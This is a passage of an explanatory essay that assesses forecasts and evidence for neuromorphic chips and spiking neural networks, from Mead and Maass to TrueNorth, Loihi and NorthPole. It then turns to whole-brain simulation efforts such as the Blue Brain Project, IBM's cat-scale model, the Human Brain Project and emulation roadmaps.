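With k = 10, this slope is 0.25 when U is 0.90 and only 0.03 when U is 0.50, so training mostly adjusts neurons that were close to firing.

Suppose the neuron in the table should have fired at step 2. Its input is a constant signal of 1 multiplied by a weight w of 0.5, so U at step 2 is 0.8w + w, or 1.8w. The error is (S − 1)², whose slope with respect to S is −2 when S is 0. By the chain rule, the slope of the error with respect to w is −2 × 0.25 × 1.8 = −0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.59, U at step 2 becomes 1.06, and the neuron fires on time.

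Researchers adopted the substituted slope because it worked, even though it is not the true one. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) later connected it to neurons that fire at random, with a probability that rises smoothly near the threshold and therefore has a real slope. The method's memory use grows with the number of time steps because, as Neftci and colleagues explain, the program has to store the state of every neuron at every step until the errors come back. The method is also mainstream machine learning's training method, and researchers usually run it on GPUs.

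### What Maass proved

The best-known theoretical argument for spikes comes from *Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1997), which sorted neural networks into three generations by their units: on-off, continuous-output, and spiking. The label "third generation" is still used, and it makes spiking networks sound like the natural successors of deep ones.

Maass began by noting that people can classify a picture in 100 milliseconds, although the signal has to pass through at least ten stages of neurons. These neurons usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so just measuring a firing rate would take 20 to 30 milliseconds at each stage. Fast computations in the brain therefore probably depend on the timing of single spikes.

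He then proved that using the timing of pulses can reduce the number of neurons a network needs. One of his functions takes two lists of n bits and asks whether both have a 1 in the same position. A single spiking neuron can compute this. The two inputs for each position share a delay that no other position has, so two pulses reach the neuron together only if they come from the same position. The neuron's threshold is one and a half times the height of a pulse, so it fires only when two pulses coincide. A network of on-off units needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) units to do the same, which means at least 101 units for lists of 1,000 bits.

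Another function determines whether any two of n numbers are equal. If each number sets when an input fires, equal numbers produce simultaneous pulses, and one spiking neuron is again enough. In networks of smooth, second-generation units, the number of hidden units needed grows in proportion to n. Maass also considered a more realistic neuron that needs six simultaneous pulses to fire. With 10,000 synapses, it could replace at least 1,663 hidden units.

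All these results concern the number of neurons a network needs. They do not show that spiking networks learn more easily, classify more accurately or use less energy. Maass chose the delays by hand and gave no method for learning them. His functions also suit spikes unusually well because they involve detecting coincidences. An ordinary computer can find equal numbers by sorting them, and a transformer multiplies signals by one another, which the units covered by his lower bounds cannot do. Maass did not predict that spiking networks would overtake mainstream machine learning.

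### Mead's efficiency argument

The hardware forecast is older and dates from 1990, when the engineer Carver Mead's *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* compared the energy that chips and brains use per operation. A microprocessor of the time performed about 10⁷ operations per second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules each. Mead estimated that the brain's synapses perform 10¹⁶ operations per second on a few watts, or about 10⁻¹⁶ joules each. By these figures, the brain was a billion times more efficient. He expected digital chips to improve only another hundredfold before transistors reached their physical limits. A digital machine that matched the brain's speed would still need ten megawatts.

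Mead also calculated that one digital operation used a million times more energy than switching one transistor. Charging the wires between transistors accounted for a factor of 100, and using thousands of transistors for each operation accounted for a factor of 10,000. He proposed keeping data close to where the chip uses it to reduce the energy used by the wires, and letting the transistors' physics do the arithmetic so that fewer were needed. For example, currents that flow into the same wire add up without an adding circuit, and the current through a transistor can rise exponentially with voltage, much as it does through a nerve membrane.

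Mead's colleague Misha Mahowald had used these principles to build a silicon retina. Each pixel outputs the difference between its brightness and a weighted average of its neighbours', which brings out edges. Mead estimated that such analog circuits use 10,000 times less energy than digital ones. He predicted that adaptive analog technology would make fuller use of silicon than any other approach. He also expected engineers to build complete analog systems on whole wafers, the discs from which manufacturers normally cut hundreds of chips, within one or two decades.

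*Our Technology*, a page from a neuromorphic laboratory at Stanford University, credits Mead with correctly predicting that computers would still use ten million times more energy per instruction than the brain uses per synaptic event. The claim is defensible for a general-purpose processor, where one instruction can use around a nanojoule. But neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and chips designed for these use far less energy per operation than the minimum Mead predicted. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, list Nvidia's H100 GPU at 5.65 trillion operations per joule, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. Mead's minimum was 10⁻⁹ joules, over 5,000 times higher. The H100 figure is a peak for simple 8-bit operations, but even if actual energy use were ten times higher, it would still be hundreds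 of times below Mead's minimum.

Mead probably overestimated the brain's efficiency as well. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) assumes 20 watts, 0.7 spikes per second and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives roughly 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation, or 300 to 3,000 times Mead's estimate. On these figures, the H100's arithmetic uses 0.6 to 6 times as much energy per operation as the brain's, although a synapse does more than multiply.

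The advice about wires has held up better. Mead (2023) reports that digital chips that keep data local have cut power by factors of 10 to 1,000. Physicists at Heidelberg University built wafers of analog neurons for research, but the wafer-sized AI processor that companies can buy, made by the American firm Cerebras, is digital.

### SyNAPSE, TrueNorth and Loihi

In 2008 DARPA started SyNAPSE, a programme to build a computer similar to a mammalian brain in form and function. Its long-range target was a machine with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would fit in less than two litres and run on one kilowatt. IBM was one of the contractors, and its researchers also simulated a network at the scale of a cat's cortex.

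IBM unveiled its TrueNorth chip in 2014. Katti and colleagues report that it has a million digital neurons and 256 million synapses, and draws 65 milliwatts. Reaching DARPA's target of ten billion neurons would take 10,000 of these chips, which would draw only 650 watts in total. But reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 chips and 25 kilowatts, not counting the power needed for communication between chips.

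TrueNorth could not train networks itself, so IBM's researchers adapted backpropagation to the chip's constraints, trained networks on conventional hardware and copied the weights to the chip. In 2016 they reported that a single chip correctly classified 83.4% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test. A larger network spread over several chips reached 89.3%, compared with about 91.7% for the best conventional network in their comparison. IBM had said that such chips could transform mobile devices by letting them interpret sights and sounds without a network connection. Phones now do this with conventional neural network processors, and TrueNorth has been discontinued.

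Intel's Loihi chip, introduced in 2017, had about 130,000 neurons and, unlike TrueNorth, could adjust its own synapses. Intel (2019) announced a 64-chip system with eight million neurons, and the company planned one with 100 million by the end of that year. It unveiled that larger system, which had 768 chips, in March 2020. In 2024 Intel installed Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons on Loihi 2 chips, at Sandia National Laboratories. Hala Point has about a ninth of the neurons in SyNAPSE's target and less than a seven-hundredth of the synapses, and it draws up to 2.6 kilowatts. It is a research machine, and neither it nor its predecessors have outperformed deep networks at a mainstream task such as language.

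### Gartner's forecast

The boldest prediction came from outside the field, from Gartner. It expected neuromorphic chips to be the "predominant computing architecture" for new, advanced AI by 2025 and to displace GPUs, according to a March 2020 Wall Street Journal report quoted in ETCentric's *Intel to Unveil Experimental Neuromorphic Computing System* (2020).

Gartner (2020) made a looser forecast in an October press release, predicting that traditional computing would hit a "digital wall" by 2025, which would force a shift to "new paradigms such as neuromorphic computing". Daryl Plummer, a Gartner analyst, named extreme parallelism and chips for deep neural networks as other short-term possibilities. A shift to almost any specialised hardware could therefore count as a success, but the forecast still required traditional methods to stop working.

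Neither version came true. Nvidia's data-centre business, which mainly sells GPUs and related equipment, had revenue of about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, while BrainChip, one of the few publicly traded makers of neuromorphic chips, had less than $1 million in 2024. Gartner was right that general-purpose processors were a poor fit for AI, but this was already clear in 2020, and companies responded by buying more GPUs.

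Gartner (2025) now lists neuromorphic chips as one component of hybrid platforms that also contain ordinary processors and GPUs. It predicts that over 40% of leading enterprises will use hybrid architectures in critical work by 2028, up from 8%. That forecast could come true even if none of those enterprises use neuromorphic chips.

| Forecast or target | Direction | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
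| Mead, 1990: digital chips will become only 100 times more efficient | Wrong | None given | Does not apply |
| Mead, 1990: analog systems on whole wafers will make the fullest use of silicon, in one or two decades | Wrong | Wrong | Does not apply |
| DARPA, 2008: ten billion neurons on one kilowatt | Not reached | None given | Does not apply |
| IBM, 2014: chips like TrueNorth could transform mobile devices | Wrong so far | None given | Does not apply |
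| Intel, 2019: 100 million neurons by the end of the year | Right | Wrong, by three months | Right |
| Gartner, March 2020: neuromorphic chips will displace GPUs by 2025 | Wrong | Wrong | Does not apply |
| Gartner, October 2020: a "digital wall" will force a change by 2025 | Wrong | Wrong | Does not apply |

Only Intel's forecast came true, and it was about the size of a machine, which Intel largely controlled. IBM's statement was barely a forecast because it used the word "could", and DARPA's was a target.

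### Counting the energy

Advocates usually support the efficiency claim by counting operations. In a conventional network, each connection requires one multiplication and one addition, together called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. A spike always has the value 1, so a connection in a spiking network needs only one addition each time a spike arrives. If the network runs for T time steps and its neurons fire in a fraction r of them, each connection needs T × r additions on average.

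*STEP* (2025), which introduces a testing platform for spiking transformers, uses 4.6 picojoules for a MAC and 0.9 for an addition. These figures match estimates for 32-bit arithmetic that Mark Horowitz of Stanford published in 2014. With four time steps and a firing rate of 0.2, the spiking network uses

4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 picojoules

per connection, 6.4 times less than the MAC. It loses this advantage if the average neuron spikes more than 4.6/0.9, or about five, times. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) gives figures for two earlier spiking language models. SpikeLM averages 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 spikes per neuron and SpikingBERT 0.2 × 16 = 3.2. By this count they would use 4.3 and 1.6 times less energy than conventional arithmetic.

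The count leaves out memory. A chip has to fetch a weight before it can add it, and *STEP* puts the cost at 3.12 picojoules per bit from a 16-megabyte cache. A 32-bit weight therefore costs about 100 picojoules, over twenty times as much as the MAC. Call this cost F. A conventional chip can often use a weight many times after fetching it once, because the same weight applies to many parts of an image or to many users' requests. Spikes arrive irregularly, which makes reuse harder. If the conventional chip uses each weight k times and the spiking chip fetches it anew for every spike, the energy per connection is

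conventional: 4.6 + F/k

spiking: T × r × (0.9 + F)

| Assumption | Conventional (pJ) | Spiking (pJ) | Lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 4.6 | 0.72 | Spiking, 6.4 times |
| Both fetch a weight for every operation | 104.6 | 80.7 | Spiking, 1.3 times |
| The conventional chip uses each weight 100 times | 5.6 | 80.7 | Conventional, 14 times |
| The same, but the spiking chip has a small memory beside each circuit (F = 5) | 5.6 | 4.7 | Spiking, 1.2 times |

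The last row shows why neuromorphic designers place memory beside computation. Spikes may account for little of the saving, though, because a conventional chip can also have small local memories.

A spiking chip must also read and write each neuron's membrane potential at every time step. If the potentials are stored in cache, four steps use about 800 picojoules of energy per neuron. That is less than one picojoule per connection for a neuron with 1,000 inputs, but 89 picojoules per connection for a neuron with nine.

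Conventional networks can save energy through quantization, which stores signals and weights as small whole numbers. By Horowitz's figures, an 8-bit multiplication uses only about 0.2 picojoules. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) finds that a spiking network with T time steps is comparable to a conventional one with T-bit signals. A four-step spiking network should therefore be compared with a four-bit network instead of a 32-bit one. When *STEP* made a similar comparison, the spiking transformer had a small advantage in arithmetic but used more energy overall because of memory.

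*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) reached a result more favourable to spiking networks. It compared spiking versions of an image network, VGG16, with quantized counterparts of the same structure. In one setting of its hardware model, the spiking version used 13% to 41% less energy in all twelve configurations. The two results are compatible because relative energy use depends on how often neurons fire and how much energy it takes to move a spike. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites evidence that on digital chips the gain comes mainly from skipping silent neurons, not from replacing multiplication with addition. *Sustainable AI* (2025) points out that conventional chips can skip zeros too.

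Published energy savings also depend on which conventional network is used for comparison. *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* (2026), on recognising signals from short-range radar, reports that a spiking version of the old image network LeNet uses about 99 times less energy than LeNet. But the lowest-energy conventional network in the same comparison used 7.35 microjoules, three to five times more than the spiking one. The figures for conventional networks are the number of operations multiplied by 4.6 picojoules, so they leave out the energy used by memory.

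### Measurements on chips

In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues at the company Applied Brain Research trained a small network to detect a spoken keyword and ran it on five kinds of hardware, one input at a time. Accuracy was about the same on all of them. Not counting idle power, Intel's spiking chip Loihi used 0.27 millijoules per decision, compared with 1.5 for Intel's Movidius, a low-power chip for conventional neural networks, 6.3 for an ordinary processor, and 29.8 for a GPU. Loihi was 110 times more efficient than the GPU but under six times more efficient than Movidius, which was aimed at the same market. Running one input at a time also put the GPU at a disadvantage, since GPUs save energy by handling many inputs together.

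In 2021 Mike Davies, head of Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, and colleagues reviewed the results that Intel and its research partners had obtained with Loihi. A few months earlier, Intel had advertised gains in energy efficiency of 30 to 1,000 times over ordinary processors and GPUs, according to EEJournal. But the review found that conventional feedforward deep networks gained little or nothing from running on Loihi. Networks with feedback, precise spike timing and sparse activity showed large gains, sometimes of several orders of magnitude, on problems such as graph search, adaptive control and certain kinds of optimization. This is strong evidence that Loihi had a niche, since Intel had an incentive to report a broader advantage. It is also evidence against brain-inspired chips displacing mainstream hardware, because the networks that gained least were the kind that most AI then used.

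One celebrated result did not hold up under later testing. In 2020 Intel and Cornell University reported that Loihi had learned to recognise ten hazardous chemicals by smell from one sample each. Intel said deep learning needed 3,000 samples, a comparison that ETCentric repeated. When Nik Dennler and colleagues later replicated parts of the study, they found that the sensors had drifted during recording, the system generalised poorly to new presentations of the same gas, and a simple lookup table did as well or better.

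Spiking networks have become much more accurate. A spiking transformer called Spikformer classified 74.8% of ImageNet's test images correctly on its first guess in 2022, and another, QKFormer, reached 85.7% in 2024. Conventional networks of similar size score about the same, while the best large ones had reached 91% by 2022 using billions of extra images. But the spiking models were trained on GPUs, as conventional ones are, and papers in this area often estimate energy use instead of measuring it. *LongSpike* (2026), for instance, reports that under 7% of its model's neurons fire at a time on long texts, but calls its energy figures a theoretical proxy.

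### Language models

The largest test so far of spiking networks on language is SpikingBrain, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025. The team converted Qwen2.5, a conventional transformer with seven billion weights, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens (word fragments). The converted model kept nearly 90% of the original's performance and, on a prompt of four million tokens, began to answer in less than a hundredth of the time.

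This speed came from changes to the attention mechanism, not from the spikes. The team had replaced standard attention, in which computation grows with the square of the text's length, with forms in which it grows in proportion to the length, and these work equally well in networks without spikes. The spikes were meant to save energy. The team estimated that they cut the energy of a multiply-accumulate operation by 97.7% (a factor of 43) compared with 16-bit arithmetic, but by only 85.2% (a factor of seven) compared with 8-bit arithmetic. The model ran on GPUs, so nobody measured the saving on a neuromorphic chip.

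In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model of 370 million weights to the brain-like chip Loihi 2. The model restricts most of its weights to −1, 0 and 1, so it needs almost no multiplication. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times faster than transformers on a small Nvidia GPU, using about half the energy. This is a worthwhile gain for a small device, but it is weak evidence about leading models, which are far larger. Katti and colleagues put GPT-4 at over a trillion weights, thousands of times as many as Abreu's model.

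### IBM drops the spikes

IBM's next chip, NorthPole, is the best evidence about which features of the brain were useful to copy. Dharmendra Modha, who had led the work on TrueNorth, presented it in 2023. Like TrueNorth, it spreads memory among its computing cores, now 256 of them, so data travels only a short distance. IBM still calls the chip brain-inspired, but it has no spiking neurons and runs ordinary deep networks using 2-, 4- or 8-bit integers.

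NorthPole classified images with a standard network, ResNet-50, using one twenty-fifth of the energy that an Nvidia GPU from a comparable manufacturing generation needed. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with three billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards and produced each token in under a millisecond. The GPU that came closest to that speed in IBM's comparison used about 73 times more energy.

The design that produced these gains also made NorthPole less flexible. It cannot train networks, and because each chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, a large model needs many chips. Still, its designers, who had a decade of experience in spiking hardware, kept the local memory that Mead had recommended and left out the spikes.

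### A narrower claim

Most advocates no longer predict that neuromorphic chips will replace GPUs. Katti and colleagues, who favour the technology, think such chips are unlikely to be used in data centres soon, even alongside GPUs. They expect its near-term uses to be in sensors, small devices and robots. Loihi 2 performs about 15 trillion operations per joule, compared with 5.65 trillion for the H100 GPU, but it would take 117 Loihi 2 chips to match one H100's peak speed. Katti and colleagues blame immature software, the difficulty of training spiking networks and a shortage of commercial tasks that suit them.

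Small drones show both the appeal and the limits of brain-like chips. In 2024 Federico Paredes-Vallés and colleagues at Delft University of Technology flew one with a spiking network on Loihi that turned its camera's signals into control commands. The network drew only 7 to 12 milliwatts, but the chip drew 940 milliwatts when idle. The drone's camera also came from neuromorphic research. Its pixels register only changes in brightness, an idea that comes from the silicon retina. Companies now sell such cameras and some brain-like chips, including SpiNNaker2, from the German firm SpiNNcloud.

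Olin-Ammentorp, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, goes further and questions the original promise by comparing the energy that brains and GPUs use per word. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about six joules per word. Language models on recent Nvidia GPUs use less. The comparison is rough, since the brain is also running a body and the GPUs are this efficient only when serving many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp concludes that neuromorphic engineers should stop competing on energy per multiply-accumulate operation and work on cheap, dense memory and on chips that learn as they operate, where the brain still has a large lead.

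Two claims from 2025 are more ambitious, but neither gives a date. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, wrote that neuromorphic research could lead to AI chips that are "orders of magnitude" more efficient. Katti and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich for spiking versions of transformers that would need 10,000 times less computation.

### The hardware lottery

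The strongest defence of spiking networks is that they never had a fair chance. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning was one of her examples. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in online videos. A year later another group did comparable work with a handful of GPUs, which were designed for games. The 2012 ImageNet winner had also relied on GPUs.

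On this account, spiking networks were unlucky in the hardware available to them. GPUs work best on large, regular blocks of numbers, while spikes are sparse and irregular. A GPU saves little computation when a neuron is silent, and it must repeat the work at every time step. Training is therefore slow, so researchers build smaller networks, which attract less money for hardware. The gap then widens because two decades of software and engineers' skills are tied to GPUs.

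One reply is that spiking networks eventually got their own hardware. DARPA, IBM and Intel spent years on it, and Intel's review still found little benefit for ordinary deep networks. Hooker's supporters can correctly answer that this spending was tiny compared with investment in GPUs, and that nobody has trained a spiking network from scratch at the scale of a leading language model. But a network's accuracy does not depend on having the right chip. Researchers can test on a GPU, however slowly, whether spikes make a network of a given size learn better. So far, spiking networks have at best roughly matched their conventional counterparts.

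Another reply is that incumbents can lose ground when a rival has a clear advantage. Google put the first of its own neural-network chips into service in 2015, and its chips now train some of the leading models. NorthPole also departed from the GPU's design. Google's chips and NorthPole both run ordinary deep networks, which already worked well on GPUs. Hooker is right that a method is in a much harder position when researchers need new hardware to show that it works.

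The hardware lottery therefore explains a good part of why spiking networks are so far behind in scale, but it isn't evidence that they would have won with equal investment. It also doesn't excuse Gartner's forecast that neuromorphic chips would displace GPUs by 2025, because the GPU's head start in software, customers and money was as visible in 2020 as its technical strengths.

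## Simulating the brain in detail

Neuromorphic engineers copied a few features of the brain that they hoped would save energy, but other researchers wanted to copy almost everything. They reasoned that since the brain is intelligent, an accurate enough model of it should be too, even if its builders did not understand why. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and IBM forecast that a supercomputer might run a human-scale simulation in 2019. Markram never produced his simulated brain. IBM's researchers matched the brain's number of synapses as early as 2012, but their simulation was not intelligent.

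### The route and its missing data

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, sets out the reasoning most clearly. They argued that copying a brain requires a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the brain as a whole. Someone could know how every piece of cortex responds to signals without knowing how these responses produce intelligence.

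Researchers first record living neurons to learn how they respond. They then preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. This gives them a wiring diagram, or connectome. Modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust them to fit the recordings, and run them on a computer. Ideally they also connect the model to a body, real or simulated, that supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

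The simplest equations treat a neuron as a single point, like the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Detailed models divide its branches into short segments called compartments and calculate the voltage Vᵢ of each one:

C dVᵢ/dt = Σₖ gₖ(Eₖ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first sum covers ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through. For channels of type k, gₖ measures how easily current passes through them, and Eₖ is the voltage they pull the compartment towards. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments, and Iᵢ is the current from synapses. To model a cell with 300 compartments and ten types of channel, researchers have to set 3,000 channel strengths, but experimenters can usually record from only a few points on a cell.

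In 2009 computers could already simulate a billion simplified neurons, but data on real brains lagged behind. The only animal with a complete connectome was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and electrodes could record only a few hundred cells at a time. Researchers simulating larger brains had to fill the gaps with statistics, such as the probability that one type of cell connects to another.

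### Markram's promise

Markram was known for recording from pairs of connected neurons in rat tissue. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The project used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small column of rat cortex in great detail. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could simulate a human brain within ten years and would then send a hologram to talk to the audience.

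His promises went beyond neuroscience. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that he suggested the model might be conscious and expected it to lead to new drugs, faster computers, and robots with cognitive skills and possibly intelligence. Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* describes his plan to model every level from genes "all the way up to behaviour and cognition". This would take about an exaflop of computing power, or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

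### IBM's cat

That November, IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses (Modha, 2009). It used 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, about 17 bytes per synapse, and ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The model treated each neuron as a single point, and much of the wiring followed a statistical map of cat cortex. When the researchers stimulated the model with the shape of the IBM logo, activity spread through it in a pattern that resembled recordings from real brains.

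Modha acknowledged the limits of the work. He wrote that the model was not learning the logo and that the cat-scale simulation, which followed a rat-scale one his group had run in 2007, did not behave like a cat. Neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire a cognitive system. But he described the goal as engineering the mind by reverse engineering the brain.

eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports that Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the announcement a hoax and a "mass deception" of the public. He wrote that the model was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity. His main scientific complaint was that IBM's simulated neurons had no branches and no detailed ion channels.

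He was right that IBM had simulated a number of neurons and not a cat's brain. But as Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* points out, neither IBM's simulation nor his own more detailed model had senses or muscles, and the activity of both looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than anything a cat does.

IBM's forecast for the human brain was an extrapolation from its own runs. One of them covered 4.5% of the human cortex at 1/83 of real time, on a machine that performed 0.5 petaflops, or 0.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running the whole cortex in real time would therefore take

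0.5 × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 920 petaflops

or nearly an exaflop. The same scaling gives 3.2 petabytes of memory. Modha rounded these figures up to more than one exaflop and four petabytes, extended the trend in supercomputer speeds, and concluded that a nearly real-time simulation at human scale "may become possible" in 2019. Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, reports that IBM expected to need 880,000 processors and hoped to have them by that year.

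### A hundred trillion synapses

IBM passed that processor count seven years early. In 2012 its researchers used nearly 1.6 million processor cores of Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, to simulate the design that became the TrueNorth chip. The simulation had 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses and ran 1,542 times slower than real time, according to results circulated in *human-scale neural network simulation* (Leitl, 2012). The number of synapses exceeded DARPA's SyNAPSE target, which was based on estimates for the human brain.

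The simulation resembled a human brain in few other ways. It had six times as many neurons as a person has, but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 1,000 in the brain by the same estimate. One second of activity took 26 minutes to compute, and nobody had trained the simulation to do anything. The run showed that IBM's software could coordinate two billion copies of the chip's basic building block. IBM's researchers wrote in their paper that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain.

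The speed forecast fared worse. No supercomputer reached an exaflop on the standard ranking test until 2022, when Frontier did so at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

### Why size was not enough

A network's function depends on which units connect to which, and on the strength and sign of each connection. For example, changing the weight on the AND unit's output from −1 to 1 in the small network that computes XOR makes it compute OR instead, even though the number of units and connections stays the same. Randomly shuffling the 60 million weights of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest would reduce its accuracy to chance.

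IBM's simulations lacked almost all of this information. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the targets of 100 trillion synapses would fill about 450 terabytes, even without recording the synapses' strengths. The 2012 simulation divided its neurons into 77 regions and based the links between regions on the wiring of a monkey's brain. A table of every pair of regions has only 5,929 entries. Within regions, the program assigned connections by probability.

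An advocate of simulation could object that a newborn's brain does not start with such a list either. It develops from a genome of about 750 megabytes and then learns, so a simulation might also begin with roughly correct wiring and learn as a child does. This is fair in principle, but the simulators would then have to know the brain's rules for growth and learning, and give the model a body and years of experience. IBM's cat-scale model did have synapses that changed with activity, but it had nothing to learn from. Even at 100 times slower than real time, simulating one year of childhood would have taken a century.

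Adding biological detail did not solve the problem either. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about 30,000 rat neurons with elaborate branches and ion channels, and its researchers took the resulting waves of activity as encouraging evidence. Frégnac (2021) replies in *How Blue is the Sky?* that earlier models had produced similar waves regardless of how biologically realistic they were. Such waves are therefore weak evidence that a model does what brain tissue does.

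*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) revisited Markram's promise in *The Atlantic* ten years after he made it. In the article, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out that the plan was circular. Markram wanted a simulation in which scientists could test ideas about the brain, but they would need very advanced ideas about the brain to build it. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach partly avoids this problem because a complete scan would replace some of the missing theory, but neither Markram nor IBM had such a scan.

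### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. A secret jury of 25 experts, few of them neuroscientists, made the selection. The project aimed to simulate the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*.

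In July 2014, about 800 scientists signed an open letter that criticised the Human Brain Project's science and management and threatened a boycott. One immediate cause was the removal of cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. All but two of the 27 scientists on a mediation committee sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that some board members' own projects had benefited. It also blamed the project for raising "unrealistic expectations". Markram lost his place in the executive leadership, and the project turned towards data tools and software for neuroscientists in general.

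The goals had begun to change before the award. Frégnac traces a shift from explaining the mind to building computing infrastructure, which suited the part of the European Commission offering the money. In 2011 Markram told the journal *Science* that his team was building a facility for making brain models, and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. The Blue Brain Project later moved its end point to 2050.

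The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project's own summary, lists 155 institutions, more than 3,000 publications and €607 million in spending, including partners' contributions. The project left behind EBRAINS, an online platform with brain atlases, data and simulation software, and had supported large neuromorphic machines in Manchester and Heidelberg. The European Commission credits it with medical advances, including a technique from Amsterdam that restores some sight to blind people.

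The Human Brain Project did not simulate a human brain. The Conversation's *The Human Brain Project*, a favourable list of the project's achievements, reports that the best software on the fastest supercomputers could simulate only 1% of a human brain. In 2012, IBM simulated six times as many neurons as a human brain has. Both figures can be right because they use different standards for what counts as simulating a neuron.

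### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is a more careful forecast than Markram's. It grew out of a 2007 workshop, and they called it a first draft and stressed how speculative it was. Their main prediction was that if models of neurons' electrical behaviour are detailed enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century, and emulating a simple mammal one or two decades earlier. The failures of IBM and Markram don't refute this, since neither scanned a whole brain and ran the result.

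In their 2025 reassessment, Zanichelli and colleagues find real progress on mapping. Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original roundworm project but roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. At $100 a neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, so today's cost would probably be higher. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. A mapped piece of human brain of the same size is less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

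Recording is further behind:

| Animal | Largest share of neurons recorded at once | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 50% | Complete, in several individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80% | Imaged, tracing under way |
| Mouse | About 1% | One cubic millimetre |
| Human | Tiny samples, in clinical settings | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked |

Even these shares overstate the field's progress. The optical method behind the largest recordings usually takes between one and 30 readings a second, too few to catch individual spikes, and sessions last only minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to keep growing but think that recording every cell in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult. Mapping can be done slowly because it uses slices of dead tissue, but recording has to work inside a living animal.

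Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. By one estimate, the simulation needs one to two terabytes of memory, which four to eight of the largest current GPUs can hold, although moving data between the chips is still a bottleneck. The bigger problem is that modellers lack data linking structure to function. Electron microscopy shows that a synapse exists but reveals little about its chemistry, and researchers have rarely recorded brain activity and mapped the wiring in the same animal. They also don't know how much it matters that models leave out details such as hormones and the non-neuronal cells called glia. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

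The roadmap's forecast for humans therefore cannot be judged yet. Its forecast for simple mammals implies a simulated mouse brain by about 2040 at the latest, which looks optimistic unless AI makes mapping and modelling much cheaper.

### The mouse cortex and the virtual fly

The most detailed large simulation so far is a model of the whole mouse cortex, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced in November 2025. It runs on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that it takes 32 seconds to compute each second of activity. The number of neurons has hardly grown since 2006, when IBM ran a mouse-scale simulation with eight million, but the new model represents each neuron in more detail, as a branching tree of compartments.

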